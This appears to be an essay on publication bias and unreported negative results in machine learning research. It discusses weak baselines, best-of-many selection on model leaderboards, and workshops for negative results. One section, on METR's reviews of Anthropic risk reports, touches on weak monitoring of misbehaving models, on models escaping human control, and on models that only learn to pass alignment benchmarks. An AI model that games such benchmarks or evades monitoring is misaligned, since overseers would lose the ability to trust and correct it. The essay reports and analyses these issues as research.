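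N = C / [t × (1 − 1/s)].

In a hypothetical example, preparing the data and training a network takes ten hours (36,000 seconds). The standard solver takes 2 seconds per use and the network is 700 times faster, so the network makes up those ten hours after about 18,000 uses. If a better standard solver takes 0.02 seconds, the network is only 7 times faster and needs 2.1 million uses to make up the same time.

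McGreivy and Hakim attribute the weak baselines partly to ignorance. Machine learning researchers often don't know which solver is best for an equation, and specialists in numerical methods seldom run the benchmarks that would show it. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will work best on a given problem. McGreivy and Hakim also blame a preference for positive results, combined with many small decisions that researchers make after seeing how the experiments came out. Weak baselines are a concern in alignment research too, for instance in the question of whether sparse autoencoders were compared with a strong enough simple alternative.

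### The same pair of methods, compared again later

Fluid solvers are unusual because decades of work had already produced strong methods that machine learning researchers overlooked. In most areas, a new method competes with others that are only slightly older. One can measure the inventors' advantage in those areas by checking whether their method still performs better when someone else compares the same two methods.

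Buchka and colleagues compared original and later tests of programs that clean up raw data from a microarray, a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. Suppose a paper introduces method B and compares it with the older method A. Later, another team tests both, either while introducing its own method C or in a pure comparison study. That team has no stake in whether B beats A, so its result is a check on the original one. Newer methods may really be better, but that wouldn't explain a difference between the original and later results, because both cover the same pairs of methods.

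Among 27 papers, Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs of methods that were compared first by the newer method's inventors and later by other people. The newer method won 18 of the inventors' 19 comparisons (95%), but only 64% of the later ones (49.5 of 77, counting ties as half). If the newer methods had been no better than the older ones, they would have won about 50%, so there was real progress, but much less than the inventors' papers implied.

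Many of the papers made several comparisons, for example on different measures of quality. When Buchka and colleagues counted each one separately, the newer method won 83% of the comparisons run by its inventors and 61% of those run by other people. Inventors evidently report some losses even in papers that favor their method overall.

Buchka and colleagues describe the study as an illustration. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors and expected those to be more favorable. They recorded only which method won, not the margin. The later comparisons may also have been flawed, since researchers promoting method C may not take much trouble over either A or B. Careless handling of both would push the results toward 50% even if B were clearly better. The sample also has a bias in the opposite direction, because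 it could include only pairs that somebody retested, and people are less likely to retest a method that already looks weak.

### Speeds that go unreported

Besides weak baselines, McGreivy and Hakim looked for results that researchers had obtained but left out of their papers. In the 82 papers, they found authors who gave running times for only some equations, or who highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. For a more systematic test, they turned to physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), the method that had frustrated McGreivy as a student.

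McGreivy and Hakim had excluded physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) from their main review because standard solvers are well known to be faster at this kind of problem. A PINN usually takes hours or days to reach good accuracy, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. This made PINN papers a useful comparison group. They collected 60 papers in which researchers had solved a fluid-related equation with a PINN and had also run a standard solver to check the PINN's accuracy, so the researchers must have noticed which was faster.

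Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 61 (80%) mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract. Of the 60 PINN papers, 5 (8%) did, and only 7 (12%) compared speed with a standard solver anywhere in the paper. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers highlight favorable speed results and rarely report unfavorable ones.

The contrast between 80% and 8% is partly due to how the two groups were selected. A paper could enter the group of 76 only if it compared speed with a standard solver, a requirement the PINN papers did not face. If researchers had a faster network but never mentioned the speedup, their paper would be missing from the first group, which makes the 80% too high by an unknown amount. Researchers are unlikely to leave out a large speedup, so the effect is probably small, but the comparison is less clean than the term "natural experiment" suggests.

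The PINN figure is more solid on its own. In 53 of 60 papers, researchers who had run both methods left out a comparison that would have counted against theirs. One innocent explanation is that everybody in the field already knew the result. In that case, specialists were not misled, but newcomers from other fields, such as McGreivy, could be.

McGreivy and Hakim note that they covered only fluid-related equations and only the problem of computing a solution forward from known conditions, so their findings may not carry over to other uses of machine learning in physics. They say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof, because the patterns might have another explanation, though they could not think of one. Their picture of the literature with strong baselines and full reporting is an estimate meant to illustrate a trend.

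### Picking the best of many attempts

A team can also produce a winner by trying many things and reporting the best. In 2010 Jelizarow, Boulesteix and other statisticians deliberately made a classification method with poor error rates look better than existing methods. Boulesteix listed the techniques in a talk about the experiment. A team can test on several datasets and report the best ones, leave the strongest competitor out of the comparison, or try different ways of preparing the data. It can also keep adjusting the method until it does well on the data at hand, which the statisticians considered the most important source of false optimism. A researcher could do all of this in good faith, without inventing any numbers. The statisticians recommended testing the final version on data that played no part in developing it.

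Rechecking a result on fresh data shows how much of it came from the search over methods. In *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, one task was to sort bacteria into groups, and the grouping scored about 20–30% lower on average on validation data. The drop was largest for the smallest samples and smallest for the largest ones, which makes sense because small samples have more noise to exploit.

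Outsiders can rarely count the attempts behind a published result. An exception came in 2025 with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using a formula similar to those that rank chess players. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

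Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site's matches from January to March 2025 and looked for models under disguised names. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A separate ranking for models that handle images contained another 16 from Meta. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. These unreleased scores were a file drawer, and the study gave outsiders a rare minimum count of its contents.

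Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest is likely to be one that came out too high by luck. If N equally good variants have scores with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score is on average about 0.56σ too high for N = 2, about 1.5σ for N = 10 and about 2σ for N = 27.

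Singh and colleagues simulated this but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed, and that they had picked this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

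Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that submits many copies and keeps the best score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If they were 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high, which is twice LMArena's figure but far below 100.

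In practice a company's variants are not identical, and the best-scoring one may really be better. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena argues that finding the better version is a legitimate use of the site. But a company that submits only one version doesn't get that benefit, and a reader can't tell how much of a lead comes from quality and how much from luck.

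The two sides also disagree over who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that LMArena had told only some companies about the option. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

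LMArena had been publishing a newly released model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the first public score could rest on the same votes the company had used to choose the model. LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 more votes came in. This addresses the effect of luck on the chosen model's score. Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently, but its plans did not include that.

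### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, adapt Rosenthal's fail-safe calculation to leaderboards. They calculate how many model variants a company could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing, which avoids having to guess how many it did try. They express the lead as a Z value, which has to exceed the usual 1.64 if the company made a single attempt, but about 2.9 if it kept the best of 27 independent variants.

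But variants of one model get many of the same questions wrong, so 27 of them offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which lowers the required Z to between about 2.3 and 2.8.

The amount of correction depends on how closely the variants' scores move together, and Yang and Chen found that the obvious way to measure this can be badly wrong. They took five variants of a small model and two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions on many subjects (MMLU) and one with 1,319 math problems (GSM8K). Across all the questions pooled together, the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the smaller benchmark has a much noisier average. It accounted for 91% of the random variation in the combined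 score, and the variants agreed much less on the math problems. The correlation that matters, the one between the combined scores, was 0.46. A researcher who used 0.90 would therefore have underestimated how much a company could gain by picking the best variant. (When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in the larger benchmark as the random element, instead of the individual questions, the correlation was 0.92, so the gap doesn't always appear.)

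They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different site, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. For 394 pairs of neighbors in the ranking, they tested whether the higher model was significantly better than the lower one. Even assuming no hidden variants, the difference was significant in only three pairs, and the median Z was 0.17. Neighbors on a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, so we can infer little from this about models far apart, but it does undermine announcements that depend on being one place higher.

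The third-place model's lead is no longer significant if its developer tried three or more variants. The first-place model had a Z of 2.61, and its lead stays significant only if the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 by a stricter calculation. Nobody outside the company can check that correlation. Yang and Chen cannot estimate how many variants any developer tried, so their method can show that a lead is fragile but not that it is false.

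### Papers on the limits of language models

Researchers also publish a great deal about what language models do badly. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, mostly preprints, along with papers from ICLR and the leading conferences on language processing. Using keywords and then a language model, they found 14,648 papers whose abstracts discussed the limitations of large language models. By the first quarter of 2025, these made up more than 30% of all papers on language models. The number of preprints on limitations had grown by a factor of 28 since 2022. Poor reasoning was the most common topic, followed by failure to generalize, made-up answers, bias and security. Among preprints, the share on security and alignment was rising.

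Kostikova and colleagues found that more than 30% of the papers they counted discuss failures, while McGreivy and Hakim found no purely negative abstracts among 232. The two counts cover different fields, but much of the difference comes from what they counted. Many abstracts describe a weakness in an existing method A and introduce a method B that fixes it. McGreivy and Hakim did not count such an abstract as a negative result unless it also reported a weakness in B. Kostikova and colleagues rated how prominent the weakness in A was.

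Their rating scale ran from 0 to 5, and people applied it to a test sample of 445 papers:

| Rating | What the abstract contains | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing about language models | 62 |
| 1 | Language models, but no limitations | 106 |
| 2 | A brief mention of a limitation, for example to justify a new method | 169 |
| 3 | One or two limitations in moderate detail, but not as the main subject | 62 |
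| 4 | Several limitations as a major focus | 37 |
| 5 | Only limitations | 9 |

Of the 383 papers in the sample that concerned language models, 72% at least mentioned a limitation, 28% discussed one in some detail, and 12% made limitations a major focus. The share of "limitation papers" can therefore vary sixfold depending on the definition. The sample was balanced by source and year, so these percentages don't describe the whole literature. Raters disagreed fairly often about the exact score, though seldom by much.

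Even on the strictest reading, many papers mainly report that a widely used system fails at something. These existing-method negatives are now common, which fits Karl and colleagues' impression that researchers find it easier to publish such results than failures of their own ideas. The evidence that new-method negatives remain rare is older. Boulesteix and colleagues' papers date from 2010 to 2012, and McGreivy and Hakim stopped collecting data in 2023. Neither team counted new-method negatives at the main machine learning conferences, so the claim that they are still rare there in 2026 is an extrapolation.

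Papers on the limitations of language models may also have a file drawer, where the unpublished null results are those in which the model did fine. A researcher who sets out to show that a model reasons badly has a more interesting paper if it does. Researchers can also try many prompts and report only those on which the model fails, just as the inventor of a method can try many datasets and report only those on which it wins. A reader who sees only the published failures could conclude that language models are worse than they are. This matters particularly for alignment, where many papers aim to show that a model can misbehave, but a reader needs to know how many cases were tested to judge how often it does.

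## Where failures drop out: surveys, peer review and company approval

Researchers, reviewers and employers can each prevent a failure from being published. The gap in the published record looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Asking reviewers to be more accepting of negative results would achieve little if researchers rarely submit them.

### Researchers who never write the paper

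Finding out where failures drop out requires following a complete set of studies from the start. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, did this with Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a program sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults, for example wording a question in two ways and comparing the answers. Researchers compete for places, and since 2010 TESS has accepted about 23% of proposals. It keeps an archive of the studies it has run, so Franco and colleagues knew the total number. TESS also requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, which makes its null results less ambiguous than most.

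The TESS archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on each one, read the papers to check that they used the TESS data, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which the search found nothing. They could establish the results of 221 studies and what became of them. They called a result strong if the researchers said that the data supported all or most of their hypotheses, and null if the data supported few or none. By that standard, 41% of the studies had strong results, 37% mixed and 22% null.

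| | Null results | Strong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers wrote a paper | 35% | About 95% |
| A paper was published | 20% | About 60% |
| Published, as a share of those written | About 57% | About 63% |

(The last row is calculated from the rounded figures above it.) Almost all of the difference arises before peer review. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, but once a paper existed, its chance of publication was not significantly related to its result. The pattern held after Franco and colleagues controlled for the researchers' publication records, their discipline and the date of the study.

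The last row is weaker evidence than the first. Only about 17 null results were written up, so journals could have been 20 percentage points less likely to accept them without the difference reaching statistical significance. Researchers presumably also wrote up the null results they thought had the best chance of publication, so a null result picked at random might have done much worse with reviewers.

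Franco and colleagues also asked researchers why they had not written up their null results, and classified 26 detailed email replies. Fifteen researchers had given up because they believed a null result could not be published, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had put other projects first. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, and left the null results from their stronger studies unpublished.

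In the TESS studies, researchers published null results about a third as often as strong ones (20% against 60%). In Nissen and colleagues' model, that ratio is above the break-even point for a field with careful experiments (9% to 15%) but well below the break-even point for a field with a lot of unreported tuning (59%).

Machine learning researchers probably write up less than a third of their null results. The TESS researchers had won a competitive grant and held expensive data, which Franco and colleagues argue should have made them keener than most to publish whatever they found. A machine learning researcher who drops an idea after two weeks has invested far less and usually has a more ambiguous result. Machine learning has no archive like the one at TESS, so nobody can check this guess directly.

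### Asking researchers what they left out

Where there is no archive, one can survey researchers about what happened to their work. Library Learning Space (2024), a site that reposted a summary of a *Nature* article, reports a 2022 survey of French researchers in chemistry, physics, engineering and environmental science. Of those surveyed, 81% had produced relevant negative results and 75% were willing to publish them, but only 12.5% had had the opportunity.

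At face value, the French figures suggest that journals are to blame and the TESS figures suggest that authors are, but the two can be reconciled. Saying that one is willing to publish is easy, while writing a paper takes weeks. A researcher who assumes that no journal wants the paper could honestly report having had no opportunity to publish without ever submitting it. The TESS study is the better guide to behavior because Franco and colleagues looked at what people did.

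*Publication and related biases in health services research* (Ayorinde, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence from a field where, as in machine learning, people often run evaluations to make a practical decision and only afterwards consider whether to publish. One study it describes is a 2007 survey by Ammenwerth of people who evaluate computer systems for health care. Respondents had published about half of their evaluations in journals, proceedings or books. Some of the rest appeared only in internal reports or student theses, and about a third of the total remained entirely unpublished. Respondents' reasons for not publishing included lack of time, doubts about the quality of the study, legal or political obstacles, and the belief that nobody else would be interested.

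Fewer than a fifth of the 722 people Ammenwerth contacted replied. Some were contacted because they had published an evaluation, so the survey may well overstate how much gets published. It also counts unpublished studies of every kind, including successes. If successes and failures went unpublished equally often, readers would have less evidence, but it would not be slanted.

Measuring publication bias requires the results of unpublished studies, which are hard to get even when a register exists. Vawdrey (2013) followed 62 completed trials of electronic health records from a public register. Among the trials whose results were known, researchers had published 35 of 38 positive ones (92%) and 12 of 16 neutral or negative ones (75%). Ayorinde and colleagues point out that this difference is not statistically significant. Vawdrey could not obtain the results of the other eight trials, which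 were unpublished and made up about an eighth of the sample, so it is unclear how large the bias was, if there was any. If all eight were positive, the publication rates would be 76% and 75%, and the bias would disappear. If all eight were neutral or negative, the rates would be 92% and 50%.

Ayorinde and colleagues also object to the common shortcut of judging publication bias by counting how many published studies are positive. In one sample of 86 health informatics evaluations, about 70% were. But nobody knows what the share would be if researchers published everything, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. The same objection applies to the positive abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim counted, so their case depends more on the comparisons they reran.

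*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey in which John and colleagues (2012) asked over 2,000 psychologists about conduct that researchers might prefer to hide, with incentives for honest answers. Two-thirds admitted to selective reporting, and 54% admitted to presenting a hypothesis they had formed after seeing the results as one they had held from the start. John and colleagues estimated that the true rates for many practices were much higher.

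Bell and Kampman suggest that such a survey would be easy to run in machine learning. They describe the equivalent conduct as testing several ideas against a benchmark and selecting only the most promising for publication. Many machine learning researchers would regard that as ordinary development work and readily admit to it. Their answers might therefore be more honest than the psychologists', but for the figures to mean much, the survey would need to ask how many ideas they tried and whether they said so in the paper. The statisticians who emailed people about random forests could not get a usable count even for a single question.

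### Reviewers, and what authors expect of them

Fifteen of the 26 TESS researchers decided not to write up their results because of how they expected reviewers to respond. Gencoglu and colleagues describe the same situation in machine learning, where authors are reluctant to report negative results, journals select against them, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Following Nissen and colleagues, they add that even if authors do most of the filtering, those authors may be responding to what editors prefer.

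So it matters whether the authors' prediction is right. Field, a researcher quoted in the *Nature* article, says that when people try to publish negative results, "they get rejected". Szpakowicz said much the same about computational linguistics. Gencoglu and colleagues cite evidence that negative results are less likely to be published even when they correct an error in earlier work.

The best evidence against editorial bias comes from medicine. Franco and colleagues cite half a dozen studies that followed papers through journals and conferences and consistently found little or no bias against null findings. Publication depended mostly on whether the researchers thought the result interesting enough to pursue. Together with the similar publication rates for written-up TESS studies, this suggests that authors in those fields are too pessimistic about publishing null results.

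It is doubtful whether this carries over to machine learning. A trial showing that a drug does nothing is useful to doctors who might have prescribed it, so a medical editor has a reason to publish it. The same reason applies to a careful paper showing that a popular machine learning method fails, but not to a paper showing that an unknown method only matches the baseline. Reviewers at machine learning conferences also have to choose a minority of submissions to recommend. Many submissions claim an improvement, and even a reviewer with nothing against negative results may rank a paper reporting a tie below the ones that do.

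Some machine learning venues publish their reviews, which makes it easier to study how peer review treats negative results. ICLR, for instance, posts reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Researchers could count how often reviewers complain that a method does not beat the state of the art, and compare the scores of papers that draw this complaint with the scores of those that don't.

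The count would be hard to interpret, though. If authors claim an improvement and a reviewer points out that a better baseline removes it, the reviewer is doing what McGreivy and Hakim wish reviewers had done for fluid solvers. The complaint is a sign of bias only when the authors openly report a tie or a loss and the reviewer holds that against them. Someone would have to read the papers to tell the two cases apart, and papers that openly report a tie or a loss are probably scarce because few authors submit them.

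*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) would provide a better test, because it asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, and a paper can be accepted without outperforming existing methods. If reviewers elsewhere are the main obstacle, negative results about new methods should be noticeably more common in TMLR than at the conferences. If they are about as rare, authors are probably choosing not to write them up or submit them. The test is imperfect, because authors used to the conferences may not bother to write such papers for TMLR either. With registered reports, reviewers accept a study before anyone knows its results, so the results can't influence their decision, but Franco and colleagues warn that these too need some incentive for authors to write up null findings.

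### What employers hold back

Researchers at a company generally need its permission to publish. A refusal is harder to study than a conference rejection, because the company has no reason to announce it and the researcher has usually agreed to keep quiet. Some organizations have a stated policy of withholding work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, adopted one when it stopped disclosing most of its research. More often, organizations publish neither a policy nor figures on how much they withhold.

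A partial exception came in 2026, when several AI companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, read internal material about their models' risks and publish a review. METR could therefore compare what a company knew with what it told the public. Regulators made the same comparison possible for antidepressant trials.

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a public report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, and it kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring for misbehaving models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

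A reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, such as keeping attackers or the models themselves from learning where the gaps were. The effect on readers still resembles outcome reporting bias, because the omitted material was less favorable than what remained. However, this is one section of one company's report, and the overall conclusion about risk still held.

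Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions, that none of their conclusions changed during its checks, and that they made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is reassuring about that review but is little evidence of how companies use such rights in general, because a vetoed review would not be published and readers would not know about it.

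METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers could therefore tell roughly how much was missing and whether it mattered. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible, in a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

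Most redactions may be harmless. METR produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. That spring, the reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also read an unredacted text and discussed what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

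These arrangements still require readers to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is a poor foundation for safety standards. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. When the methods are this unsettled, other researchers need to see the evidence themselves, not just an auditor's verdict, to find out whether the methods are any good.

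METR's reviews also don't cover ordinary unpublished negative results, because they examine a company's claims about the risks of particular models. If a company's researchers spend six months on a training technique that doesn't make models more honest, and the company decides not to publish, outside reviewers have no reason to hear of it.

### A cap on preprints

Researchers who expect reviewers to reject a negative result can usually still post it as a preprint. The largest preprint server is arXiv, where volunteer moderators check submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two submissions a month across all subjects. Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who write with AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September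 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected submission uses up one of the two places. According to the same article, arXiv complained of "thin" papers, with little content and a narrow scope, and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several. Submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while other categories had roughly doubled.

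The cap may discourage negative results. An author with three papers ready and two places will probably hold back the one that reports a failure, since it is the least likely to attract citations. The risk of losing a place to a rejection adds to this, because a moderator could consider a short note saying that a method did not work on two datasets too thin. This is an inference from the rule, and there are no data yet on which papers people have held back.

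There are also reasons to think the effect is small. Few researchers finish more than two papers a month, so the cap binds few of them. It applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, and telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do this. The cap could most affect people who work alone and quickly, often with AI tools, who are also best placed to write up many small failures with little effort. It has not reduced total submissions so far. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October.

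Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record each month to its volunteers' available time, and argues that this amount should depend on how much science people are doing. Someone who uses AI to run analyses overnight can now get from one question to the next in days. Most of the answers will presumably be negative, so a limit on papers per person would mainly affect negative results if researchers wanted to publish them one at a time.

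Under the cap, a researcher can still put twenty failures into one paper, and that might suit readers better. Boulesteix and colleagues similarly preferred to see negative findings inside large comparison studies. A researcher who wants to publish a single failure without a preprint can write a blog or forum post, or submit to a workshop that asks for such papers.

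## What workshops devoted to negative results achieved

If failures go unpublished mainly because reviewers demand improved results, a venue without that demand should attract many of them. Machine learning researchers have run several such venues since 2020. The best known is the workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB). In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (2020), its founders described an experience they assumed every researcher had had. Someone has an elegant idea that the literature supports and colleagues admire, but it doesn't work when they implement it, even after they check the code for bugs and redo the mathematics.

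### Six editions of I Can't Believe It's Not Better

The first workshop took place online in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organizers limited it to probabilistic machine learning, in which researchers build models from explicit assumptions about probability. Researchers in that area state a model's assumptions, fit the model and check the result in separate steps, and the organizers thought this would make it easier to criticize an idea that had not worked as well as its inventor hoped.

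ICBINB had two tracks, one for unexpected failures of new approaches and the other for problems with widely used metrics, baselines or datasets. In the first track, the organizers preferred papers that explained why the approach performed poorly, but they would accept a paper without an explanation if it showed why the failure was interesting. They wanted reviewers to reward understanding and transparency rather than high performance. One of their criteria was "vulnerability and honesty in discussion", particularly when authors wrote about their own method.

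The list of accepted papers published by ICBINB (2020) has 34 entries. Sixteen of them went into a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, PMLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* The organizers then changed the theme with each edition:

| Edition | What the organizers asked for | Number of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2020, online | Ideas in probabilistic machine learning that should have worked; flawed default practices | 34 accepted, 16 in the proceedings |
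| NeurIPS 2021, online | "Beautiful" ideas from any part of machine learning that do not work yet | 14 in the proceedings |
| NeurIPS 2022, New Orleans | A stated hypothesis about deep learning and an experiment that refutes it | 7 in the proceedings |
| NeurIPS 2023, New Orleans | Failures of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT | 10 in the proceedings |
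| ICLR 2025, Singapore | Failures of deep learning on practical problems | 43 submitted, 14 in the proceedings |
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | Limitations of large language models and failed attempts to fix them | 36 in the program |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the proceedings leave out many accepted papers. Reviewers nominate papers for the volume, and authors can decline, usually to submit the work to a bigger conference later. For example, the 2022 program of NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshop includes a talk by De Bartolomeis on defenses that mathematically guarantee a network's resistance to small malicious changes in its input, but the paper is not in that year's volume. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that networks with these guarantees were less accurate and less robust than networks with ordinary defenses.

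The organizers also give an Entropic Award for the most surprising negative result and a Didactic Award for the best-explained paper. One of ICBINB's first Entropic Awards went to "Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection", by Le Lan and Dinh. A density model estimates how probable each input is, so an obvious way to find anomalies is to flag improbable inputs. Le Lan and Dinh argued that this method can fail even when the model's estimates are perfect.

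Rewarding surprise makes sense if one accepts Frankel and Kasy's view that a result is worth publishing when it is far from what people expected. But it also gives the workshop its own publication bias, because a paper on a method that failed as expected is unlikely to be accepted. The papers therefore can't be used to estimate how many methods were tried, even on the topics they cover.

### What a good negative paper contains

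The 2022 organizers gave the clearest instructions, asking authors to state a hypothesis drawn from theory or earlier work, refute it by experiment, and if possible find out why the idea had not worked (ICBINB, 2022). The seven papers in that year's proceedings, PMLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* (2023), follow these instructions to varying degrees.

Likhomanenko and colleagues followed it closely in a paper on speech recognition. Transcribed recordings are expensive, so researchers often train a model on a small number of them, have it transcribe other recordings, and then train it on those transcripts, called pseudo-labels. The model usually trains on its single best guess, a "hard" label. In a related technique called distillation, one model learns from another's full set of probabilities, a "soft" label, which might be 70% for one letter and 30% for another. Soft labels contain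 more information, so Likhomanenko and colleagues expected them to make training on pseudo-labels faster and more accurate.

Training with soft labels sometimes collapsed, and the model settled on the same kind of degenerate output for each short slice of audio. The researchers proposed that hard labels avoid this because the training procedure scores the whole transcript at once, which forces the slices to be consistent with each other, whereas soft labels impose no such constraint. Several experiments supported this explanation. The methods they tried for preventing the collapse brought soft labels closer to the accuracy of hard labels but not above it.

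Someone with the same idea can learn from this paper that the obvious version fails, what probably causes the failure, and how much the known fixes help. The diagnosis also weakens the usual objection that the code was at fault and not the idea, because a bug would be unlikely to produce the pattern that the explanation predicts.

*Lempel-Ziv Networks*, by Saul and colleagues, is a plainer case of a new method that only matched an existing one. Earlier researchers had classified very long sequences well by comparing the pieces that a compression program would break them into. Their method had worked on malware files up to 200 million steps long, but only for discrete data such as bytes. Saul and colleagues built a neural network that did something similar for continuous data. The network worked, but across a variety of datasets and tasks they could not get it to meaningfully outperform a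 standard long short-term memory network, a design from 1997.

They also drew attention to poorly tuned baselines in newer research areas. A team that spent less effort tuning the old network might have beaten it and published a success, as happened with many of the fluid solvers that McGreivy and Hakim rechecked. This is a useful lesson about comparisons, but it doesn't explain why imitating compression failed to help.

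A convincing negative result about a method that other people already believe in can take a lot of computing. Several papers had reported that re-initialization, which means resetting a neural network's weights partway through training, made networks perform better on new data. Zaidi and colleagues trained more than 15,000 image classifiers and found that re-initialization helped when they used no other technique for preventing overfitting. When they added the usual techniques and tuned them carefully, it gave little or no further benefit, except on data with many wrong labels, where it still helped significantly.

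So the earlier papers were not wrong, but their finding mattered less in practice than it had seemed to. Few academic groups could do 15,000 training runs for a workshop paper. If Zaidi and colleagues had done only a few dozen, a skeptic could reasonably have said they missed the right settings.

A failure can also show that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Moturu and colleagues trained a network to find tumors in whole-body scans and got promising results on small patches of the images. On entire scans, the same network missed more than half of the tumor sections in the dataset. A paper reporting only the patch results would have made the network look successful, although clinicians need it to work on whole scans.

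### From researchers' own ideas to other people's models

The founders' story of 2020 was about the failure of a researcher's own idea, but by 2026 the organizers were asking for failures of methods from earlier literature. The ICBINB call for that year required a full paper to contain four things: a precisely stated problem, a solution "as proposed in prior literature", the negative outcome with figures and error bars, and an investigation of why the solution did not work as promised. A researcher whose own new method has failed can easily meet the first and third requirements, but not the second and fourth, because the method has not appeared in earlier literature.

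The 2025 ICBINB call already included the requirement about earlier literature. The criterion about vulnerability had been dropped by the 2023 edition. ICBINB's *Call for Papers* (2023) listed clarity, rigor, novelty, discussion of limitations and reproducibility, which are sensible criteria but could apply to almost any venue.

The change is easy to exaggerate. The 2020 workshop already had a second track for default practices, and accepted papers that year included "Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?", about a well-known technique. In 2026 the organizers still invited papers on promising ideas that had not produced the expected gains. They also accepted two-page "tiny papers", which only had to present a challenge involving language models and describe the negative outcome.

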